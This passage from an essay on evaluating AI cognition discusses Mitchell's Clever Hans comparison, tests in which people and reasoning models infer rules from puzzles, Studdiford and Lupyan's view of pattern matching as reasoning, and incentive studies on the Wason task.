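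The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a broader version of this point in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. She recalls Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Its answers matched those of someone who could count, and it took a control experiment by the psychologist Oscar Pfungst to show that it was reading the questioner's facial expressions to know when to stop tapping. The horse failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when it couldn't see the questioner's face.

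Mitchell's group found this kind of difference on visual puzzles that require working out a rule from examples. When people solved a puzzle, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models. The models' other rules either didn't fit the examples or fitted them without capturing the intended idea. The gap may partly reflect poor explanations, since a model's explanation can misdescribe its computation. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell argues that AI works through non-human cognitive mechanisms. The puzzle results are consistent with this view but can't establish it alone.

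### Pattern matching as a way of reasoning

Studdiford and Lupyan use pattern matching to mean more than the shallow associations people usually have in mind when they say a model is "only matching patterns." In their account, people and models compare the whole situation with what they know, at several levels of abstraction. "Chicago" brings to mind an outdoor scene with fixed compass directions, which plainly stay the same when someone turns around, while a painting brings to mind a room, where compass directions rarely come up.

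They argue that this approach suits everyday problems, in which details usually matter. Whether a falling object breaks depends on what it is made of and what it lands on. Ignoring such details mainly helps with formal tasks such as logic and arithmetic, which people find difficult and often do with diagrams or on paper. Even people who know a formal rule don't always apply it. Lupyan found in 2013 that people who can explain how to recognize an even number still sometimes call 798 odd, and that many who get it right consider it "less even" than 400.

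Pattern matching can also be quite abstract. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) reports that models can often recover the meaning of a text after random nonsense strings have replaced most or all of its content words. With few or no familiar content words left to associate, the models must be using grammar and the overall structure of the text. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas consider pattern matching a key ingredient of intelligence, not an alternative to it.

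This view differs from the claim that models answer by a fixed response curve, because the pattern matching Studdiford and Lupyan describe responds even to details it should ignore. If replacing coffee with stew changes how much the stove matters, the stove does not have a fixed weight. Pattern matching can still meet the working definition of reasoning, as long as the answer depends on the right facts.

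The account's weakness is that it can explain almost any error after the fact. It predicts that details will matter, but not which ones. Language model scores help because they partly predict which questions people will miss, but they don't explain why.

Other psychologists attribute the same errors to limited time, memory and attention, and argue that people do reason from an abstract model of the world. If so, giving people more time or a stronger incentive should reduce the influence of irrelevant content. Lampinen and colleagues offered one group £0.50 for solving the Wason task, on top of a standard payment of £2.50, and found no significant change in accuracy or in the advantage of realistic rules. The bonus was small, and most people found the task very hard, so a fairer test would use easier questions such as the one about the stew.
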